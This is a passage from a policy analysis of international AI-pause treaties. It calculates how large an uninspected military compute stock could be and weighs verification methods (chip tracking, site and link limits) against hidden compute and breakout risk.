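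Other features of an exclusion would lengthen the warning. The follower in the model secretly resumes its whole national programme, while a ministry limited to excluded chips might have 1% of that compute. By the square-root rule, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed. In the simplified formula, that raises a 12-month catch-up time to about 28 months, if the ministry learns from the leader as easily as the whole country would. If the treaty fixed the excluded stock in H100e, the stock would not grow during the pause, so the window would shrink only as fast as the ministry found better methods.

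That reassurance no longer holds if the ministry already has a copy of the best model, because it has no gap to close. Gan considers two countries with equal capability and compute, where any secret progress immediately puts the cheating country ahead. Whether they can cooperate, and for how long, depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a lead equal to six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement in his example can start. If it takes 12 months of progress, cooperation can be supported until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

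### What a successful breakout would be worth

Gan assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier, and he acknowledges that nothing in the calculation produces that loss. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause. But the leader then restarts with all the compute it has accumulated and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, so the breakout gains the follower nothing if the prize goes to whoever gets there first. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace.

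There are other reasons to think that a small excluded stock would give little advantage. The easiest breach, a run of 10^24 FLOP, produces a model weaker than some that anyone can download. Even a much better model, run on a ministry's 500 H100e, could do only a tiny fraction of the work that American models do, because American companies and agencies together have about 15 million H100e, 30,000 times as many. Plan A uses a similar comparison to argue that a hidden project would need more than ten years.

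Rivals could also abandon the pause once they discovered the breakout. In the example, the leader would restart because doing so regains 1.2 units of strategic value and loses 0.8. This threat weakens if an open race is very dangerous. In Gan's separate simulation, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe when both countries race from the start. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat would not deter the cheat. It becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive.

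A single strong model could most plausibly be decisive in cyber operations, where even a temporary lead is useful. An attacker needs only one way into a network, and access gained during the lead may last after the other side catches up. Such an operation may not need many chips. At the rate Nick Corvino assumed in ChinaTalk, 500 H100e could process about 9.6 billion tokens a day, more than ten times what the Pentagon's AI agents handled during the war with Iran. Even if the forbidden model took ten times as much computing per token, the ministry could run it at roughly the scale of all those agents. How long the lead would last is uncertain, because defenders can use strong models to find and fix the same weaknesses.

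Automating AI research could be worth more, but it needs more compute. Better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. In Gan's example, research with the same compute goes ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom, and the second half of the scale takes only about three of the 18 months, so a small lead could grow quickly. But under the square-root rule, a ministry with 1% of its rival's research compute would go a tenth as fast with the same model. Even with the best model on the scale, it would go only about as fast as the rival could with the weakest. Its advantage would therefore depend on keeping the rival paused.

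Even people who expect very fast progress disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. The critic who compared AI with missile launches put the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and was unsure whether that would bring dominance in every area. Someone who helped write the AI Futures Project's plan replied that a gap of a few months could be fatal.

After training a model on excluded compute, a state might also get around its shortage of chips by copying the weights to commercial clusters, which the treaty allows to go on running existing models. A forbidden model answering questions looks much like a permitted one unless inspectors can check which weights are loaded. With that check, inspectors at civilian data centres might be the first outsiders to learn of the breakout, but only after the military had its model.

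## How large a capped exclusion can be

Limiting the excluded stock is the one defence against breakout that works even if nobody notices the run. A ministry with too few chips can't finish a forbidden training run, whether or not a rival is watching. To set the limit, negotiators would have to:

1. choose the capability they want to deny, and estimate how many FLOP it takes with present methods;
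2. choose the longest run that could go unseen, which gives the number of chips it needs;
3. allow for the efficiency gains that will come before the next review of the cap;
4. subtract the hidden compute the state might have;
5. compare what remains with what the armed forces need.

The steps apply a single rule. Excluded compute plus hidden compute must stay below the requirement, because a state that breaks the treaty can use both. As a formula:

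largest cap in H100e = F / (10^15 × u × T × g^n) − H

F is the number of FLOP, u is utilisation, T is the length of the run in seconds, g is the factor by which methods improve each year, n is the number of years until the next review, and H is hidden compute in H100e.

### Working from a run of Grok 4's size

Suppose the negotiators want to deny the ministry any model that could be trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using 2025 methods. That figure is only a stand-in for a dangerous capability. Using it also assumes that the ministry doesn't already have such a model, since training one further might take only about 2,000 H100e for a year.

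At 40% utilisation, the ceiling is 145,000 H100e for a 100-day run and about 40,000 for a year-long one. The lower figure is safer because a closed military site might hide a run for a year. Runs could last even longer if a treaty slows progress, which would weaken the usual reason for keeping them short. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) puts the practical limit on run length at 740 days in that case, compared with about four and a half months at today's growth rates. A 740-day run would lower the ceiling to about 20,000 H100e.

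The parties must also choose how often to review the cap. The chemical weapons treaty's 1997 inspection rules still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months (Uppsala University, 2026). If the parties review the cap every two years, the year-long ceiling falls to about 4,400 H100e if methods improve 3-fold a year, or 1,100 if they improve 6-fold. The parties have to use the figure for the end of the interval because a ministry could start its run the day before the review. With yearly reviews and 3-fold gains, they could allow 13,000, so the armed forces would benefit from more frequent reviews.

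These figures count from Grok 4's release in July 2025. A treaty signed in mid-2027 would therefore start with a ceiling of 4,400 or 1,100, and its drafters would still have to allow for gains up to the first review.

Hidden compute is the hardest input to estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives a rough upper bound on the worldwide total. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million untraced. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most sites above about 10,000 H100e, because they need large cooling equipment that looks odd beside a small building, but can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner works to conceal them.

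The table applies the rule with different amounts of hidden compute.

| Run the cap must prevent | Cap with none hidden | With 10,000 hidden | With 100,000 hidden | With 500,000 hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days, 2025 methods | 145,000 | 135,000 | 45,000 | None |
| One year, 2025 methods | 40,000 | 30,000 | None | None |
| One year, after a year of 3-fold gains | 13,000 | 3,000 | None | None |
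| One year, after two years of 3-fold gains | 4,400 | None | None | None |
| One year, after two years of 6-fold gains | 1,100 | None | None | None |

If 500,000 H100e are hidden, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario, no cap above zero satisfies the rule. An exclusion would be safe only if the capability the treaty aims to deny took more than 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 12 times Grok 4's total training compute. That threshold doesn't include any allowance for better methods.

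Hidden chips are probably less useful than excluded ones, because their owner has to scatter them and keep them secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suppose for illustration that splitting a run of 100,000 H100s across 20 sites might raise its cost by 30%. On that assumption, 500,000 hidden H100e would do the work of about 385,000, still far above every ceiling in the table.

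It is reasonable for negotiators to deal with hidden chips first when a state has 500,000 of them and only 4,400 excluded chips. But the excluded chips are the more dependable part of a plan to cheat, because a ministry can use them openly, with a good power supply and no fear of discovery. The table also suggests that the search for hidden chips would have to find sites as small as 5,000 H100e. Once the ceiling has fallen to 4,400, a single undiscovered site of that size breaks the rule, and satellites may miss it.

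### Starting from the legal threshold

If the negotiators want to prevent any breach of a training threshold, the capability of the resulting model doesn't matter. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that give a number for where the ban should begin, and the highest is 1,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and others chose 10^25 in a 2025 proposal. Andrea Miotti and colleagues chose 10^27, as did Anthony Aguirre.

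| Proposal | Ban begins at | H100e for 100 days | H100e for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 79 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 790 |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 79,000 |

To keep excluded military computing from breaking the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP within a year, the cap would have to be below 100 H100e on the treaty's first day. The draft's separate limit on post-training is 10^23 FLOP, which a single eight-chip server would reach in a year.

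A real training run provides a check on these figures. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model trained on a Swiss supercomputer, estimates that the largest version took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and that 4,096 chips could train it in about 90 days, including overheads. That implies about 21% utilisation, roughly half the base case. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP in a year would take about 150 H100e. A negotiator could fairly argue for 150 on the grounds that a ministry would do no better than a capable public laboratory, though 150 chips would be no more useful to an air force than 79.

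A more suspicious negotiator would calculate a smaller cap. The draft counts the faster 8-bit operations in full, and with 8-bit arithmetic and perfect utilisation, 16 H100e reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The draft already lets anyone keep that many chips undeclared, so under these assumptions a military exclusion could not add any more.

### What the cap could limit

Negotiators could cap the exclusion by limiting the stock of chips, the work the chips do in a year, the size of each site, the links between chips, or the kind of work allowed.

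The calculation most directly supports a limit on the total stock of chips. Inspectors could check this limit mainly by tracking chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and would count broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a method from nuclear inspection, in which inspectors check a building's design for secret rooms. Chip tracking and design checks could both work at a military site if inspectors saw the site before the secret work began and then counted only what went in and out.

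The weakness of a stock limit is that an excluded site is a good place to hide chips, since it already has guards, power and cooling. If inspectors can't go in to recount, they have to rely on controlling what enters through the gate. Allies could also pool their allowances. Ten countries with 4,400 H100e each would have 44,000, enough for a training run of Grok 4's size in under a year even with 2025 methods. To prevent this, a treaty would need a joint cap for allies or a ban on lending excluded chips.

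A yearly FLOP budget would limit how much computing the excluded chips do, so a ministry could keep spare chips for a war. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests a similar system that would track how much compute each country's military AI development uses, as inspectors now track nuclear material. The budget equivalent to the 4,400 H100e cap is 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP a year, assuming 40% utilisation.

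However, running models also uses FLOP. The generous estimate for the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal was 9,500 H100e, and keeping them busy all year takes about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A cap that allowed this would also allow 120 training runs at the MIRI draft's limit. Unless the treaty counted FLOP over any 12 months, a ministry could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January to complete a run of twice the annual cap. Inspectors would also need to measure how much computing was done. An electricity meter outside the fence would show only the most that the chips could have done, and would become less informative as chips grew more efficient. Meters inside the chips would be better, but Scher and colleagues think two to five years is a realistic time to develop chip controls that could withstand a competent government.

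A limit on the size of each site is the easiest to monitor from outside. Miotti and colleagues would ban processing speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, equal to 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20, equal to 100,000. If negotiators applied the lower limit to each excluded site, satellites could help check compliance, because a site's cooling equipment becomes conspicuous at about that size. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one test of automated satellite analysis found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below.

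Such a limit still allows many small sites, and if developers can train a model across distant sites, 20 sites of 5,000 chips could work as one cluster of 100,000. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the institute added a memory limit to its 16-chip rule because a cheater could connect thousands of small groups over the internet. A single site of 5,000 chips also becomes dangerous as training methods improve. After two years of 3-fold annual gains, it could train a model that matches Grok 4 in about 11 months. A site limit therefore works only alongside a limit on the total across all sites.

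Limiting the links between chips can slow the training of a model while still letting it run, because training requires far more communication. During training, groups of chips must keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights. For Meta's Llama 3.1, Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group of 128 H100s would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. To answer questions, the same group would need to take in at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second, 1.5 million times less. Their illustrative rule allows fast links within each group but only 125 kilobytes a second between groups. Even if better methods cut training traffic 10,000-fold, as they assume is possible, the limit would still slow training about a hundredfold.

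Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build this in under two years, mostly with existing equipment. But loading Llama's weights over such a slow connection would take 75 days, so the operator would need a fast connection every day or two, and somebody would have to watch what passed through it. Images and video need more data than text. Inspectors would also need cameras and visits to make sure nobody had added a secret cable. The exclusion would therefore cover only the content of the work, and the machines would be open to inspection.

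Link limits would do much more to prevent a new frontier training run than to prevent smaller runs or post-training. One group of 128 H100e would need about 310 years for a run of Grok 4's size, and a ministry with 100,000 chips in separate groups would be no closer to a new frontier model than one with 128. But one group could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, and could repeat DeepSeek's post-training of R1 in seven weeks. Much of reinforcement learning is generating attempts, which the groups can do separately. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limits might not slow training much if developers came to spend most of their compute using models to write training data.

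The last form permits running models but not training them. If this is only a written rule, it is the same exemption by purpose that existing AI laws contain, and an outsider can't check it. Hardware might make it checkable. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that run models efficiently but are very inefficient at training, and estimate that developing and testing them would take at least two years, before mass production. They warn that a skilled adversary might get around the restriction by moving the missing operations to other chips. They are more optimistic about domestic regulation, where the owner mostly obeys the law.

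A run-only rule also doesn't stop the ministry from running a dangerous model it already has. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without further training. The more chips the exclusion allows, the more of this computing the ministry can do.

### Safe caps and military demand

The roughly 47,000 H100e that American agencies have announced already exceed the year-long ceiling of 40,000 and are more than ten times the cap of 4,400.

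| Machine or request | H100e | Multiple of a 4,400 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2,560 | 0.6 |
| Chips from the $0.8 billion already shifted | 16,000 to 32,000 | 4 to 7 |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 10 |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure request | 84,000 to 168,000 | 19 to 38 |
| Spy agencies' $9 billion request | 180,000 to 360,000 | 41 to 82 |
| AI Arsenal request | 590,000 to 1.2 million | 130 to 270 |

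Congress may not fund the requests, but a government that has just asked for that many chips is unlikely to accept a limit of 4,400.

The armed forces may need to exclude much less computing from inspection than they want to buy. At the conversion rate and 55% utilisation that Nick Corvino assumed in ChinaTalk, 4,400 H100e could process about 46 billion tokens a day. That is some fifty times what the Pentagon's AI agents handled during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's unclassified portal could run on inspected chips, since inspectors could learn less of value from it. On those figures, a few thousand H100e might cover the most secret work for now.

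If demand grew fivefold each year, it would use up that margin in about two and a half years, while the cap kept falling. The estimate also leaves out satellite images and intercepted signals, which may make up most of the secret work.

El Capitan needs separate treatment because it couldn't simulate warheads with nine-tenths of its chips removed. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors restrict the precision of a chip's arithmetic to tell AI work from other work. Warhead simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, and chips are many times slower in that format than in the 8-bit and 16-bit formats that AI training uses. If El Capitan could do only 64-bit arithmetic, it could still simulate warheads but would count as far fewer H100e. The parties would still need a way to enforce the restriction on a machine that foreigners can't touch, and a laboratory that has begun using AI in its simulations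 would object.

### Four positions on the exclusion

Some researchers would allow no exclusion at all. Koopmanschap and Barten hold that any capacity large enough to violate an agreement must be under control, whoever owns it. Scher and colleagues accept lighter checks at sensitive sites but require verification everywhere. Their draft allows exceptions, such as medical AI and self-driving vehicles, but these remain subject to oversight. Scher and Thiergart go further and advise governments to keep AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities, because putting them there would make later verification much harder.

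The arithmetic supports this position if the training threshold is 10^24 FLOP or a state might have hundreds of thousands of hidden chips. The position is weaker politically, because a general staff that can't keep a single secret computer may prefer to have no treaty, which would leave every state's chips uninspected. Koopmanschap and Barten say they assess only technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty, which may stop verification sooner than any technical limit does.

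A small cap that shrinks at each review allows some secrecy and still follows the rule, at least where hidden compute is small. It is also relatively cheap to check, which may matter a great deal. In Gan's model, a rival with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the monitoring cost he assumes, two such countries can't start an agreement, but they can if monitoring costs half as much. Counting chips at a gate should cost far less than checking what thousands of chips are doing, though Gan doesn't discuss this and a count would miss chips that never passed the gate.

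The objection to a shrinking cap is that armed forces would have to keep giving up equipment that works. To go from 40,000 H100e to 4,400 in two years, a ministry would have to put almost nine-tenths of its excluded chips under inspection. Earlier arms treaties also required large cuts, but they set a fixed level to reach, while this cap would have no lower limit. The naval powers scrapped dozens of capital ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads under the START treaty of 1991. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could tighten such limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both Washington and Beijing approved it. The ministry giving up the chips might therefore only need to persuade its own government to block the change.

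Others would accept a much larger stock if the hardware could only run models. This fits what the agencies say they want the chips for, and with link limits the AI Arsenal could go ahead at nearly its full size. The restriction protects best against training a new frontier model from scratch, poorly against further training of a model the ministry already holds, and not at all against use of a dangerous one. It also depends on some access for inspectors and on equipment that engineers haven't yet proved against a determined state. It may be the best compromise available for a treaty that aims mainly to stop ever-larger training runs, but it allows too much for one that aims to keep models below a certain level of skill in cyberattack.

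The remaining position is to exclude military compute without a tight cap and accept the risk. Its defenders can say that a treaty covering only companies would still slow most AI development, and that a ministry with a few thousand chips would remain far behind companies with millions. Daley describes a weaker bargain that would suit this position, although he doesn't propose a military exclusion. Two rivals would keep developing AI but would declare and monitor large training runs, so that neither surprised the other. An unlimited exclusion would make the declarations and monitoring less complete, but it would not break a limit on capability, because the bargain would not include one.

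He adds that the whole position holds only if countries expect any lead to be temporary, because otherwise they would not value warning. If a few months' advantage could become permanent, the leader has little reason to join the treaty and the follower has strong reason to use its excluded chips. The cap would also be much harder to add once the armed forces had the chips.

### How much doubt to tolerate

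Defensible assumptions can produce caps that differ by a factor of more than 600. A negotiator who assumes 100-day runs, 2025 methods and no hidden chips gets 145,000 H100e. One who assumes year-long runs, 8-bit arithmetic, perfect utilisation and two years of 6-fold gains gets 220 H100e, before subtracting any hidden chips. Better measurement would narrow the range, but someone would still have to decide how unlikely a danger must be before it can be disregarded.

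Daley recounts that the negotiators of a nuclear test ban faced the same choice in early 1963. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections each could make on the other's territory every year. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, and Washington wanted seven. Each inspection gave some assurance but also a chance to spy. Each government chose its number according to how much doubt it could accept, and Daley stresses that neither number came from a seismologist.

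Opponents of the ban also drew on real technical uncertainty. A state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, but how well this would work depended on the rock, the cost of the digging and the other traces it left. Opponents assumed that it would work well and treated any remaining chance of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what a cheating state would lose if caught. Daley expects the same dispute over compute. Utilisation, algorithmic efficiency and the number of hidden chips are all open to argument, and a negotiator who assumes the worst value for each can always arrive at a cap of zero.

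He recommends that the two sides test monitoring methods together before their positions become fixed, using agreed assumptions about how a cheater would behave. Scientists spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests before governments adopted their ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but a similar effort for AI would have to work in much shorter cycles. He also wants monitoring systems to reveal whether a party is complying and as little else as possible, and to let that party check what inspectors recorded. A total number of chips reveals less than a record of what each chip did, which is another reason to cap the stock.

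In 1963 the governments settled the argument over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. It took them until 1974 to agree to cap those tests at 150 kilotons.
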